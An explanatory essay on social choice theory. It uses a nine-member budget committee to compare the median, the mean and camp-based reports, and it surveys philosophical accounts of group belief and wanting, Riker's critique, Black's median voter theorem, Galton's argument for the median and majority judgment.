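# What does a divided group want? Median, mean and clusters as ways to define a collective position

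## The problem, shown on one committee

Groups often have to act or speak as one while their members disagree. A city council passes a single budget, and an expert panel publishes a single forecast. Social choice theory studies how to combine many views into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who favoured rival ways of counting votes. The field grew rapidly in the twentieth century with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Duncan Black and Amartya Sen.

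Much of that work concerns elections, but the basic difficulty is easier to see with a number. Suppose a committee of nine must set one budget for a project, between 0 and 100 thousand pounds. Such decisions are ordinary, and the statistician Francis Galton (1907) was already advising councils on how to settle money grants and juries on damages.

Each member has an ideal point, or peak, which is the figure he or she likes best on the scale. The list of all nine peaks is the committee's profile. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that turns any profile into one collective position. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) defines a rule as a function over all the profiles it admits, so a committee that adopts one has also settled how it will handle disagreements it has never had.

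Two obvious rules are the mean and the median. The mean is the sum of the nine figures divided by nine. The median is the fifth figure in ascending order, with four on either side. A committee with an even number of members has two middle figures, so it needs a further convention, such as taking the lower one, accepting anything between them, or tossing a coin.

The committee could also adopt the figure that the most members name (plurality rule), or let the chair decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a formula for the number of possible rules, which grows quickly. If the nine members only voted yes or no on a proposal, and a tie were a third possible result, there would be 512 profiles and 3 to the power of 512 rules, a number with 245 digits. Most of these rules are silly, but arithmetic alone can't identify a sensible one. Duncan Black, who discovered that the median voter's choice wins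 majority votes when the options lie on a line, held that a good procedure selects the option that stands highest "on average" in the members' preferences. In *Arrow's Work and the Normative Theory of Committees*, Black (1991) concluded that there is more than one acceptable procedure because there is more than one concept of average.

### Three profiles

How much this matters depends on the shape of the disagreement. Here are three versions of the committee.

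| Profile | The nine ideal points | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Skewed | 10, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 90, 100 | 20 | 33.3 |
| Two camps | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 10 | 45.6 |

On the evenly spread committee, both rules give 50. They agree on any profile that is symmetrical around its middle, so a committee like this could work for years without anyone asking which rule it uses.

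On the skewed committee, seven of the nine members want 25 or less, and the other two want 90 and 100. The median is 20. The mean is 33.3, which is more than seven of the members want and over eight points from anyone's ideal point. Plurality rule would give 10. If the member who wants 100 resigns, the median falls from 20 to 17.5, midway between the new middle pair, and the mean falls from 33.3 to 25. Galton noticed that removing one value from a series shifts the median by only half a place, but can shift the mean a great deal if the series is short.

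Whether that steadiness is welcome depends on whether the extreme figure is a mistake or a real preference. Dietrich and List count it in the median's favour, using the example of a crowd guessing the weight of an ox, where a few people mistakenly write down zero or a million pounds. Nobody wants those errors to affect the result, but the member who wants 100 for the project actually prefers a bigger project.

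The third committee consists of two camps, with no stray figures. A camp is a set of members whose views lie close together and far from everyone else's. A group is polarised if it is made up of a few large camps with little between them. *On the Measurement of Polarization* (Esteban and Ray, 1994) describes a polarised society in much the same way, as one whose members are very similar within each cluster and very different across clusters. The two high members of the skewed committee could be called a small camp or outliers, and no definition will settle every such case.

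Here the median is 10. Five members get what they asked for, and the other four get a budget 80 below what they wanted. The mean is 45.6, which nobody asked for. It is 35.6 above what the five wanted and 44.4 below what the four wanted.

The median is also unstable in this profile. If one member of the larger camp changes sides, the median jumps from 10 to 90, while the mean moves only from 45.6 to 54.4. If that member resigns instead, four members remain on each side, and the middle pair is 10 and 90. The median has then shifted by only Galton's half a place in the order, but here that spans nearly the whole scale.

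### Is the middle a compromise?

We cannot tell from the nine figures alone whether 45.6 is a compromise. Each figure is an ideal point, the member's favourite budget, and we would also need to know how the members feel about all the other budgets.

The usual assumption is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a member likes a budget less the further it lies from their ideal point on either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with tax rates. A libertarian's favourite rate is lower than a socialist's, but each likes other rates less the further they are from their favourite. If the members of the two-camp committee have single-peaked preferences, all five in the low camp prefer the mean, 45.6, to 90, and all four in the high camp prefer it to 10. Of those three figures, the mean is then everybody's second choice.

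The assumption of single-peaked preferences can fail. Suppose five members want to patch an old bridge, which costs 10, and four want a new one, which costs 90. The mean, 45.6, would pay for only about half of a new bridge. The five would prefer the repair to that, and the four may well too, so the mean would be the worst of the three amounts for all nine members. Their preferences dip between two better options, so they are not single-peaked.

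Even where it holds, single-peakedness is a weak assumption. It does not determine how a member ranks budgets on opposite sides of the peak, so a member whose ideal point is 50 may prefer 20 to 60. Many researchers therefore make a stronger assumption. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) notes that papers on dividing public money commonly assume that voters judge a budget by its distance from their ideal one. It also describes a rival assumption, Leontief utility, under which voters divide each item's actual share by its ideal share and judge the budget by the smallest ratio.

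Distance and ratios can rank budgets differently on the nine-member committee if whatever the project does not receive goes to other work. Suppose a member wants 10 for the project and 90 for the rest. By distance, budgets of 0 and 20 are equally bad, since each is ten away from the ideal. By ratios, a budget of 0 scores zero, because the project gets none of its ideal amount, while a budget of 20 scores 0.89, because the other work still gets 80 of its 90. Two members with the same ideal budget can therefore feel quite differently about a cut.

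### Two positions, or none

Instead of a single figure, the committee could report two positions, 10 with five members behind it and 90 with four. This describes the committee well, because readers can reconstruct the whole profile from it. But the treasurer cannot pay out both amounts. "Group position" has several meanings, and a good description of a group need not be a decision by it. Reporting positions by camp also works only if the group has distinct camps. On the evenly spread committee, the gaps between neighbouring positions are all equal, so there is no obvious place to divide the members.

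Or the committee could report that it has no position. The Stanford Encyclopedia records as a serious view that disagreement on some questions may be so deep that forming a collective view is undesirable or even counterproductive. Under a related rule, a statement counts as the group's only if every member accepts it. All nine members of the two-camp committee agree that the budget should be between 10 and 90, but they don't agree on any narrower range. A less strict rule, requiring seven votes out of nine, narrows the range to between 30 and 70 for the evenly spread committee and to between 10 and 25 for the skewed one. With two camps the range remains 10 to 90, since neither camp has seven members.

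If the committee has no position when the financial year begins, the project may get last year's sum, or it may get nothing. If it gets nothing and preferences are single-peaked, all nine members are worse off than they would have been with 10.

### What kinds of view can go in

Budgets are convenient because they are numbers, but people hold many other kinds of view. Dietrich and List (2010), in *The aggregation of propositional attitudes*, separate beliefs about how the world is from desires about how it should be, and on-or-off views from those that come in an order or in measurable degrees. A yes/no judgement is an on-or-off belief, a probability is a belief with a measurable degree, and a preference ranking is a desire that comes in an order. A profile can contain any of these, but the available rules differ because the median needs values that run from lowest to highest, while the mean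 needs values that can be added and divided.

| Kind of view | What a member might submit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20 for the project | Yes | Yes |
| Division of a fixed sum | 50, 30 and 20 for three projects | Item by item, though the results may not add up to 100 | Yes |
| Probability | 0.7 that the work finishes on time | Yes | Yes |
| Grade or verbal likelihood | "Unlikely" | Yes | No |
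| Yes/no judgement | Yes, the project is needed | Yes, the majority's answer | Only as a share, such as five ninths |
| Ranking | Project A over B over C | Not directly | Not directly |

Rankings need their own rules, such as majority votes between pairs of options, or the Borda count, which scores each option by how often voters rank it above the others.

Even if the numbers can be added up, their mean has no fixed meaning when the choice of scale is arbitrary, as Dietrich and List point out. Averaging temperatures in Celsius and then converting to Fahrenheit gives the same answer as converting first. But the average severity of several earthquakes depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic, which is a problem if either scale is equally acceptable. The same problem can arise with money. Suppose the skewed committee thinks in proportions, so that going from 10 to 20 is as big a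 step as going from 50 to 100. Averaging on that logarithmic scale and converting back gives 22.3 instead of 33.3. The median is 20 on both scales.

### What the choice of rule decides

The choice between the median and the mean most visibly affects who gets their way. On the two-camp committee, switching from the median to the mean raises the budget from 10 to 45.6, much closer to the 90 that four members want. Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, say that a switch of rule protects a minority when it moves the outcome closer to the median ideal point within that minority. They find that averaging does this if the minority carries enough weight, or if the majority's outcome is bad enough for it. In an earlier paper, *Protecting Minorities through Voting Rules*, they argue that protection matters because, where opinions are very far apart,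 minorities may question the legitimacy of majority voting and turn to civil disobedience or violence. But averaging also lets two members of the skewed committee pull the budget above what any of the other seven wants. This could be called protection too, though the seven might disagree.

The rule also decides whether strength of feeling counts. The median and the mean of the ideal points both leave it out, because the nine figures show only which budget each member prefers. A member at 90 pulls the mean up by the same amount whether a budget of 10 would close that member's department or merely disappoint. To take that difference into account, the committee would have to collect more information. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey for choices between two options: if the stakes differ from voter to voter, weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake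 gives the greatest total benefit. Suppose the two-camp committee must choose between 10 and 90, and each of the four high members has twice as much at stake as each of the five low ones. With equal votes, 10 wins by five to four, but with weighted votes, 90 wins by eight to five. Someone has to measure the stakes, however, and that means comparing one person's gains and losses with another's. Such comparisons are among the oldest disputes in the field, and Arrow thought they had no meaning.

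Finally, a member can gain by exaggerating under the mean, but not under the median if preferences are single-peaked. The nine figures that reach the chair may therefore depend on which rule the committee has announced.

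## What it means to say that a group wants something

Suppose five members of the two-camp committee want a budget of 10 and four want 90, and the chair tells a newspaper that the committee wants 10. The chair could mean that most members want 10, that all nine have agreed to support 10, or that 10 is now the committee's policy and the treasurer will pay it. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

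### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

List (2014), in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, distinguishes three things we can mean when we attribute an attitude to a group. An aggregate attitude is a summary of the members' attitudes, produced by an aggregation rule. A common attitude is one that every member holds and believes the others hold, with every member also believing that the others believe everyone holds it, and so on. A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent in its own right, with beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them. Courts, companies and states arguably qualify as agents, but the people standing in Times Square at a given moment do not.

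An aggregate attitude on a question usually depends only on the members' attitudes to that question. If no member changes their figure, the median and the mean stay the same. A common attitude also depends on what the members believe about one another. A corporate attitude can depend on the members' views about related questions and on how the group has organised itself. An agent has to be reasonably consistent, but majorities on connected questions can contradict one another, so a group agent must sometimes overrule the majority on one question to respect the majorities on others. A state can even act on views formed inside its intelligence services about matters most citizens have never considered.

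Aggregate attitudes need not have any effect within the group. A pollster can average the opinions of everyone born in 1990, even though they share only a birth year. The average starts to matter when somebody acts on it or a rule gives it force, as electoral law does. Common attitudes help people coordinate. For example, a banknote keeps its value because people believe that others value it. False beliefs about other people can have a similar effect. List cites research on campuses where students thought their peers were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they themselves were. This belief may keep the drinking going even if many of the drinkers dislike it. Corporate attitudes guide what the group does.

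The two-camp committee has an aggregate attitude once someone picks a rule. The median gives 10 and the mean gives 45.6. The members also agree that the project should get at least 10. This becomes a common attitude if they read out their figures in one room, but not if they hand sealed figures to the chair, because then nobody knows what the others wrote.

A corporate attitude requires some organisation. If the standing orders make the median binding, the committee's corporate position is 10, and it remains 10 if a member of the larger camp has second thoughts after the meeting. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Believing is said of groups in many ways* that a group can have such an attitude without being an agent, so a budget committee can have one even if it does too little to count as an agent. A jury, for example, performs too few actions to be an agent, but it can have a view of its own because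 rules settle how it arrives at one.

### Riker and the will of the people

By this definition, an aggregate attitude exists only relative to an aggregation rule. The question of what the two-camp committee wants in aggregate is incomplete until we name a rule, just as the distance to a town depends on whether you drive or fly.

The political scientist William Riker drew a much more dramatic conclusion in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982). He argued against the ideal that "what the people, as a corporate entity, want ought to be social policy", a definition of populism quoted in Econlib's *What is populism*. Riker held that no will of the people exists apart from the voting procedure that generates it. The core elements of this research programme, according to *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014), include the possibility of majority cycles, where majorities prefer A to B,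 B to C and C to A. They also include the finding that different voting methods can pick different winners from the same votes. On the strongest reading, election results are arbitrary and meaningless. Mackie, a political theorist and one of Riker's main critics, notes that this reading was influential in English-speaking political science, though far from all social choice theorists accept it.

A result can depend on a rule without being arbitrary. On the evenly spread committee, the median and the mean are both 50, so a chair who reports that the committee wants 50 is fairly safe whichever they meant. On the two-camp committee, such a report means little until the chair names the rule. How much the choice of rule matters therefore depends largely on how often real electorates produce conflicts between rules. According to Ingham (2013), the main response to Riker, which Mackie developed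 in the most detail, challenges the factual premise about social choice paradoxes. *Can populism be defended* presents Mackie's book as powerful on the evidence but less convincing on why Riker might be wrong in theory.

That verdict seems fair. If rules rarely conflict, most election results are more robust than Riker feared, but this does not help a committee that has already split five to four. It also would not restore the idea of the people "as a corporate entity". An electorate whose members all agree has a clear aggregate attitude under almost any rule, but it still may not be an agent.

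### Four accounts of group belief

Much of the philosophical debate concerns belief, so it is easier to start there and come back to wanting afterwards.

Anthony Quinton (1975), in a passage that List quotes, called talk of group minds "plainly metaphorical". On his view, known as the summative account, saying that a group believes something is an indirect way of saying that all or most of its members do. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued against this account with an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* retells. A company has a dress code committee and a phone system committee, which happen to have the same members. All of them think spandex is wrong for the office and know that the others think so. The dress code committee may well have a view on spandex, while the phone committee has none. Counting the members' beliefs cannot distinguish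 the two committees, because their members are the same.

Most theorists accept the objection, although Angelo Corlett has defended a simple summative account. Pettigrew offers a more modest defence. Someone who says that Russia believed in 1916 that Rasputin was evil is probably telling us how widespread the view was, and counting the people who held it is the right way to measure that.

In *Modelling collective belief*, Gilbert (1987) proposed joint acceptance instead. A group believes a claim if its members have openly expressed their willingness to accept it together, and all of them know this. No member has to believe it personally. Pettigrew gives the example of a hiring committee whose three members all rank one candidate, Caleb, third out of four. Each of the other candidates is somebody's last choice, so the members agree to present Caleb as the best. We would naturally say that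 the committee believes Caleb is best, though none of its members does. *When do groups know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes jurors who set aside inadmissible hearsay. They can accept together that a defendant is innocent while each privately doubts it.

Jennifer Lackey, in *The Epistemology of Groups*, objects that joint acceptance makes it too easy to avoid lying. Suppose the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all believe that smoking is dangerous, but jointly accept that it is safe so that they can honestly say so. On Gilbert's account, the company then believes that smoking is safe and does not lie when it says so. Pettigrew replies that the company may believe this in one sense and still be liable. For example, a host sees the start of a phone message warning that one of the bottles in the fridge contains white spirit, does not open the message to find out which,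 and pours a guest a drink from that bottle. The host did not know that the drink was harmful, but is to blame for not finding out. On this reply the company is still to blame, though many people would also want to call it a liar.

Lackey attributes the premise-based account to Philip Pettit. On this account, if everyone agrees that a conclusion holds exactly when several premises all hold, the group believes the conclusion when a majority believes each premise. In Pettigrew's example, 100 testers watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through 100 safety tests. Each tester is convinced that the batch passed every test but one, with a different exception for each tester. So nobody believes the batch is safe. But for any given test, 99 of the 100 believe the batch passed it, and it seems right to say that the team believes the batch is safe.

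Lackey objects that a company could keep changing its aggregation rule until it got a convenient belief. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that nothing in the account allows this, since a group's charter may fix the rule. Pettigrew raises a more serious problem in an earlier blog post, also called *Believing is said of groups in many ways*. He imagines three scientists with misleading evidence about smoking. Each is 99% sure that it does not cause two of three diseases and 93% sure about the third, which is a different disease for each scientist. If belief requires 95% confidence, two of the three scientists believe each premise, so on the premise-based account the group believes that smoking is safe. But their average confidence in each premise is 97%, and if the three risks are independent, confidence in all three premises together is 0.97 cubed, or about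 91%, which is below the threshold. The obvious fix is to pool the members' degrees of confidence instead of their yes/no beliefs.

Lackey's own proposal, the group agent account, requires that a significant percentage of a group's operative members, those with the authority to settle its view, believe the claim, and that their combined grounds are not substantively incoherent. The blog post tests this on a tobacco board of eleven, all of whom believe that tobacco causes cancer. Six believe it because they think tobacco contains harmful chemical A but not harmful chemical B, and five because they think the reverse. If the board then tells the public that tobacco is harmless, it is surely lying. But the members' grounds contradict each other, so on Lackey's account the board did not believe that tobacco causes cancer and therefore had no such belief to lie about.

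Lackey's defence is that a group whose members hold a belief for opposite reasons cannot plan around that belief or adjust it to new evidence. In an example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, half of a department backs a job candidate for being the best researcher, and the other half, who want to wreck the department, back the same candidate for being the worst. Good news about the candidate's research would support the shared view for one half and undermine it for the other. The reviewer answers that coherent grounds can cause the same problem. Suppose some security advisers judge a country stable because of its economy and others because of its politics. If the economy worsens, it is unclear whether the group should still believe the country is stable.

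*The Group Agent Account and the Pluralistic Ignorance Problem* (2025) raises a different difficulty. Every member of a jury privately thinks the defendant is guilty, because of a racial bias that each hides from the others. But they weigh the evidence scrupulously and acquit. On Lackey's account, this jury believes that the defendant is guilty.

### From believing to wanting

Quinton's account carries over easily to wanting, since we can count what members want just as we count what they believe. Joint acceptance arguably works better for wanting than for belief. Shokri, in *Group Belief*, objects that joint acceptance turns belief into a decision. Two chess players who are short of a piece may agree to treat a captured black queen as a second white one, but neither believes that it is white. This is a real objection to joint acceptance as an account of belief, because a belief is supposed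 to fit the world. The objection has little force for a budget, because the committee's job is to decide on a figure, and the figure of 45.6 does not have to be true.

Gilbert thought that groups could have preferences of this kind too. *Collective preferences, obligations, and rational choice* (2001) describes someone whose ideal walk follows rougher paths than "we prefer as a family", and suggests that every member of a family might prefer something other than what the family prefers. Lackey's point about lying also matters less here. A committee that settles on 45.6 and announces that it wants that figure deceives nobody, unless it adds that this was every member's favourite.

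The parts of the accounts that concern grounds are harder to apply to what a group wants. Premises can settle a budget only if the members also share a standard for turning facts into amounts of money. Conflicting grounds matter less for a budget, since a treasurer can pay out a sum that people voted for from opposite motives, though the conflict may return when circumstances change. Pettigrew suggests that we might judge a group belief by how often groups with the same pattern of opinion have been right. A budget can't be judged this way unless the members share a goal.

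To apply all four accounts to the two-camp committee, we need to give its members some reasons. Suppose all nine agree that the budget should be 90 if the old bridge is unsafe and traffic will grow, and 10 otherwise. The four high members accept both claims. Three of the low members deny only that the bridge is unsafe, and the other two deny only that traffic will grow. So six of the nine think the bridge is unsafe, and seven think traffic will grow.

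| Account, adapted to wanting | What the two-camp committee wants |
|---|---|
| Summative | 10, if five out of nine is enough |
| Joint acceptance | Whatever all nine openly agree to stand behind, perhaps 45.6; nothing if they cannot agree |
| Premise-based | 90, since majorities accept both claims |
| Group agent | Not 10, since the low members' reasons conflict; 90 only if four out of nine is a significant percentage |

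We can also infer what a group wants from its behaviour. Pettigrew describes a university whose pay and promotion practices are best explained by a belief that women's labour is worth less than men's, though nobody there believes it. In the same sense, a committee that denies a project resources for ten years might want it to fail, even if no member does.

### Whose views, at what level, how large a share

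Pettigrew thinks the rival accounts mostly capture different meanings of the same ambiguous sentences. Even when a sentence clearly reports an aggregate attitude, the hearer may not know whose views it summarises. "Russia" means the Russian population in the sentence about Rasputin, but a few diplomats in a sentence about what Russia expected from the peace talks with Germany at Brest-Litovsk in 1917. Some people's views may also carry more weight than others'. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, imagines a group whose rules give experts five points and everyone else one, so that two experts outweigh eight colleagues by ten points to eight. If two of the committee's high members were engineers with five points each, the committee would favour 90 over 10 by twelve points to five.

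A statement about what a committee wants can summarize the members' figures or the reasons behind them. With the reasons given above, summarizing the reasons instead of the figures changes the answer from 10 to 90. Pettigrew suggests that which to summarize depends on what we hope to learn. In the pencil sharpener example, we care about the testers' views on each test, while in the Rasputin example we care how many people held the opinion, whatever their reasons.

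A claim about what a group thinks or wants also requires that enough of its members agree, and people can differ over how many that is. If 62,820,011 Russians had thought Rasputin evil and 62,820,010 had thought him good, Pettigrew would hesitate to say that Russia believed him evil. Broncano-Berrocal uses the example of the Brexit vote, in which 52% voted to leave the European Union and 48% voted to remain. Some people would accept "Brits believe the UK should leave" on those numbers and others would not, and their dispute is partly about what "enough" should mean. The required share can rise with the stakes. Agreement among 70% of a climate panel might satisfy a curious reader, but not a minister who has to make a decision.

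The views of the remaining members also matter. Pettigrew would accept the claim about Russia if 70% thought Rasputin evil and 30% were undecided, but would reject it if the 30% thought him good. He therefore suggests that the relevant number may be supporters minus opponents. On the two-camp committee, that is five minus four, or one.

### Should we stop saying it?

Pettigrew argues that, because of this ambiguity, we should stop ascribing beliefs to groups, at least where misunderstanding is likely. The premise that these ascriptions have many meanings seems secure, because each of the four accounts handles some cases that another cannot.

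The next premise is that hearers often cannot tell which meaning the speaker intends. Suppose a newspaper reports that Bangladesh believes Russia's invasion of Ukraine is just, when top officials believe this but the public does not. Readers who know little about Bangladesh cannot tell which group the report is about. Those who already think of Bangladeshis as militaristic will apply the report to everyone, count it as evidence for their view, and read the next such report the same way. This is plausible, but Pettigrew supports it with invented cases and has no figures on how often readers misinterpret such reports. His evidence that speakers overlook the ambiguity is that nearly all philosophical accounts offer a single meaning, which is better evidence about philosophers than about newspaper readers.

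Pettigrew's argument also requires the misreadings to be far from the truth. People rarely confuse the two meanings of "bank", which are far apart, and the meanings of "fake news" that they do confuse are close together. Pettigrew argues that with group beliefs, confusion is common and the errors are large. On the two-camp committee, anyone who takes "the committee wants 10" to mean that all its members want 10 is wrong about four of them, by 80 each. On a committee whose members all wanted between 9 and 11, the same mistake would hardly matter.

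On this argument, such errors also do harm. The report about Bangladesh could stir up hostility towards ordinary Bangladeshis. People who hear that "the LGBT+ community" believes something may imagine an organisation with official procedures and treat self-appointed spokespeople as its representatives. Pettigrew takes this worry from Adolph Reed Jr., who wrote against talk of "the Black community" in the 1990s. The harm varies with the subject, and a remark about a hiring committee seems unlikely to do much.

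The remaining premise is that we would lose little by giving up these phrases, since they don't convey the speaker's meaning to an audience that misunderstands them. But we also use them to hold organisations responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that lawsuits against tobacco companies seem to presuppose that companies literally have intentions. It also argues that ascribing attitudes to groups helps us predict what they will do. Pettigrew can answer that a court may instead say "most of the directors believed it".

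In the earlier blog post, Pettigrew had defended only pluralism, the view that different senses of group belief suit different jobs. For example, if most of a company's board knew the truth, a fine might be appropriate because it would lead shareholders to put pressure on the board. If the fault lay in the company's procedures, a court might order it to change them. Broncano-Berrocal is also a pluralist and continues to ascribe beliefs to groups. The pluralists have the better case for large organisations, where spelling out the meaning every time would be laborious. For a small committee, Pettigrew's advice takes almost no effort to follow, since "five members want 10 and four want 90" is only a few words longer than "the committee wants 10".

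### What the summary is for

According to List, an aggregate attitude can describe the members' attitudes, as an opinion poll does, or extract the information they hold, as a prediction market does when people bet on an election. A group that has to act also needs an aggregate attitude to make decisions.

The mean alone describes the two-camp committee poorly, because a reader told only that the average was 45.6 would picture a moderate committee. Reporting the two camps and their sizes describes it far better. But the treasurer needs a single sum, and 45.6 is a serious candidate for that purpose.

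If the nine figures were guesses at the cost of a repair, all that would matter is how close the summary came to the true cost. The group could then reasonably give the two engineers' guesses extra weight, or even ignore everyone else's. A prediction market similarly gives well-informed people more weight, because they have more reason to bet. That may improve a forecast, but an opinion poll that oversampled the well informed would misdescribe the public. And if the engineers also got extra weight in setting the budget, the other seven members could fairly object, since the budget affects them too.

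## The median: the position no majority would move

In February 1907, Francis Galton wrote a letter to *Nature*, titled "One Vote, One Value", about juries that assess damages and councils that vote sums of money. According to Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Galton held that each member should have equal authority, and asked how to get from their many estimates to the right conclusion.

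Galton rejected the average because it "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a phrase Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*. If twelve jurors average their figures, each £12,000 that one juror adds to an already absurd demand raises the award by £1,000. If the jury takes the median instead, a juror whose figure is already above the middle gains nothing by increasing it.

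Galton's case for the median was that any other figure is either too low for most voters or too high for most voters. In a follow-up letter, he wrote that every other estimate is "condemned in advance" by most of the voters. Wallis (2014) describes the original letter as an argument on democratic principles. The argument holds even if there is no correct sum, whereas Galton's better-known article of the following week concerned guesses at the weight of an ox, which did have a correct answer.

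In 1899, Galton proposed a quick way to find the median in a meeting without asking anyone to name an exact figure. The chair names two sums and takes separate shows of hands for less than the lower sum, for something in between, and for more than the higher sum. Galton assumed that the members' figures followed a bell curve and calculated the median from the three counts. With sums of 35 and 65, the evenly spread committee would vote three, three and three, which puts the median at 50. The two-camp committee would vote five, none and four. The method gives no answer in this case because no bell curve has an empty middle.

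### Black's theorem

Galton's argument has a small gap, because people who think a figure is too low don't necessarily prefer the median to it. On the skewed committee, where the median is 20, the member who wants 15 thinks 10 is too low but might still prefer 10 to 20. Duncan Black closed the gap in 1948 with what is now called the median voter theorem. If the number of members is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, the median ideal point beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

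The proof compares the median, *m*, with any lower budget, *y*. The member whose ideal point is *m* prefers *m*. So does every member with a higher ideal point, because *y* and *m* are both below that member's ideal point and *m* is closer to it. Together these members are more than half of the committee, so *m* wins. The same argument in reverse shows that *m* also beats any higher budget.

On a committee of nine, the five votes for the median come from the fifth member in the order and the four members on one side. On the two-camp committee, the median, 10, therefore beats the mean, 45.6, by five votes to four. A majority prefers the median to any other budget, so no majority would vote to move away from it.

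With an even number of members, the result is slightly weaker. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, shows that no budget between the two middle ideal points can lose a majority vote, but none beats all the others. In Black's version, the chair breaks ties.

Black expected single-peaked preferences to be common for numerical questions such as the school-leaving age. Without them, there may be no option that beats all the others, a situation Black called "by no means exceptional" (quoted in Vlek 2009, *Duncan Black*). The theorem also requires the options to lie on a single line. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out that it does not extend to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension.

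The case for the median also depends on a change needing only five votes out of nine. As we saw, a seven-vote rule cannot narrow the two-camp committee's range of 10 to 90, and Miller's general result shows that even a six-vote rule cannot. If a change needs six votes, no budget between the fourth and the sixth ideal point can be defeated, and on this committee those points are 10 and 90. Requiring one extra vote therefore removes any advantage 10 had over 45.6 or even over 90.

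### The smallest total distance

A second argument for the median does not mention voting. Add up the distances between a budget *x* and the nine ideal points:

S(*x*) = |*x* − p₁| + |*x* − p₂| + … + |*x* − p₉|

The median is the budget that makes this total as small as possible. Raising the budget *x* by a small amount *d*, without passing anyone's ideal point, moves it *d* further from every member at or below *x* and *d* closer to every member above. If L members are at or below *x* and R are above, the total changes by *d* × (L − R), so it falls while R is larger than L and rises once L is larger. With an odd number of members, the total is therefore smallest at the middle member's ideal point. With an even number, it is smallest anywhere between the middle two.

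| Committee | Total distance at the median | Total distance at the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 200 | 200 |
| Skewed | 190 | 246.7 |
| Two camps | 320 | 355.6 |

If every thousand pounds between the budget and a member's ideal point does the same harm, whoever the member is and however large the gap already is, then the median does the least total harm. This is a strong assumption, and it requires comparing one member's losses with another's, which Black's theorem does not require.

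### Steady until the middle is empty

The proof also shows why extreme values have so little effect on the median. L − R depends only on which side each member is on. If a clerk types 1,000 instead of 100 for the highest member of the skewed committee, the median is still 20, but the mean rises from 33.3 to 133.3.

The median can withstand more than one such error. If four of the nine figures are nonsense, the median, which is the fifth figure in order, still lies between the lowest and highest of the five sound ones, because there are too few bad figures to push it out of that range. A single bad figure can move the mean to any value if the scale has no limits.

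This protection is very useful when the sound figures are close together. On the two-camp committee, they may include both 10 and 90, so a guarantee that the median will stay between them is not much use. As we saw, a single member changing sides moves the median from one end of that range to the other.

Suppose four members are at 10, four are at 90, and the ninth is somewhere between them. The ninth member's figure is then the median, so if that member says 37, the committee's position is 37. If that member moves, the mean moves only a ninth as far. When preferences depend only on distance, Miller writes, the other voters "in effect disappear from view", since they can move about on their own sides of the median without affecting any majority vote. The evenly spread committee also has a middle member, at 50, but the neighbours at 40 and 60 keep the median within that range however far the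 middle member moves.

The jump is a particular problem when the members are a sample of a larger group. Suppose a town draws committees of nine by lot, and 55% of its residents want 10 while 45% want 90. In about 38% of these committees, most members will want 90, so the median will be 90. Two committees drawn from the same public could easily announce opposite positions.

### What the losing side can say

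The four high members of the two-camp committee can complain that the median doesn't depend on how far the losing side is from it. The budget is 10, which is 80 below what they want, and it would still be 10 if they wanted only 20.

One reply to the charge that the median ignores distance is that it minimises the total distance to members' positions. Moving from 10 to 45.6 would bring four members 35.6 closer to what they want and take five members 35.6 further away. But the four can object that, at 10, all of the distance falls on them. If being 80 away is more than twice as bad as being 40 away, the total distance is the wrong thing to minimise.

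The second complaint is that almost half the group can have no effect on the result. With 51 members at 10 and 49 at 90, the median is 10. On the committee of nine, the four high members could all change their figures to anything from 0 to 100, and the median would still be 10.

Balinski (2018), in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, answers a similar charge, that a voting method based on medians neglects some voters. He argues that no voter is neglected, because the middle shifts whenever someone arrives, leaves or changes an evaluation, and its value may then change. If the half below the median were neglected, the half above it would be too, and so every voter would be neglected.

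This is a fair description of the evenly spread committee, where the member at 90 would bring the median down to 40 by switching to 10. It is less convincing for two camps, where the high members matter only in that they would win if someone from the other side joined them. Majority rule treats every losing minority this way, so people who accept a five-to-four vote between 10 and 90 have little reason to object to the median when it gives the same result. Their better objection is that a budget, unlike a yes/no question, allows intermediate answers, and the median here is not one of them.

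Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call rules of this kind "uncompromising". A rule is uncompromising if a member whose ideal point is above the chosen position can change it to any other point above that position without affecting the choice, and likewise for members below. They write that such a rule makes no attempt at "splitting the difference". The term is technical, and an uncompromising rule can still choose a position most people would call a compromise, such as the median of 50 on the evenly spread committee.

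The best defence of this property is that it removes the reward for taking an extreme position. Border and Jordan prove that, if members judge budgets by distance and the rule respects unanimous agreement, every rule that members cannot manipulate is uncompromising. A committee that wants to split the difference therefore has to accept that members may gain by misreporting what they want. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely they are to try it, and nine colleagues who know one another's departments well may have little room to exaggerate.

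### Majority judgment

The median can also be applied to grades instead of ideal points. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a voting method called majority judgment, in which voters grade every candidate on a verbal scale such as Excellent, Good, Fair and Poor. The candidate with the highest median grade wins. Their *Judge* presents the method as part of a new model of social choice to replace the traditional one. Balinski credits Galton with the idea of using the middlemost value as a democratic criterion.

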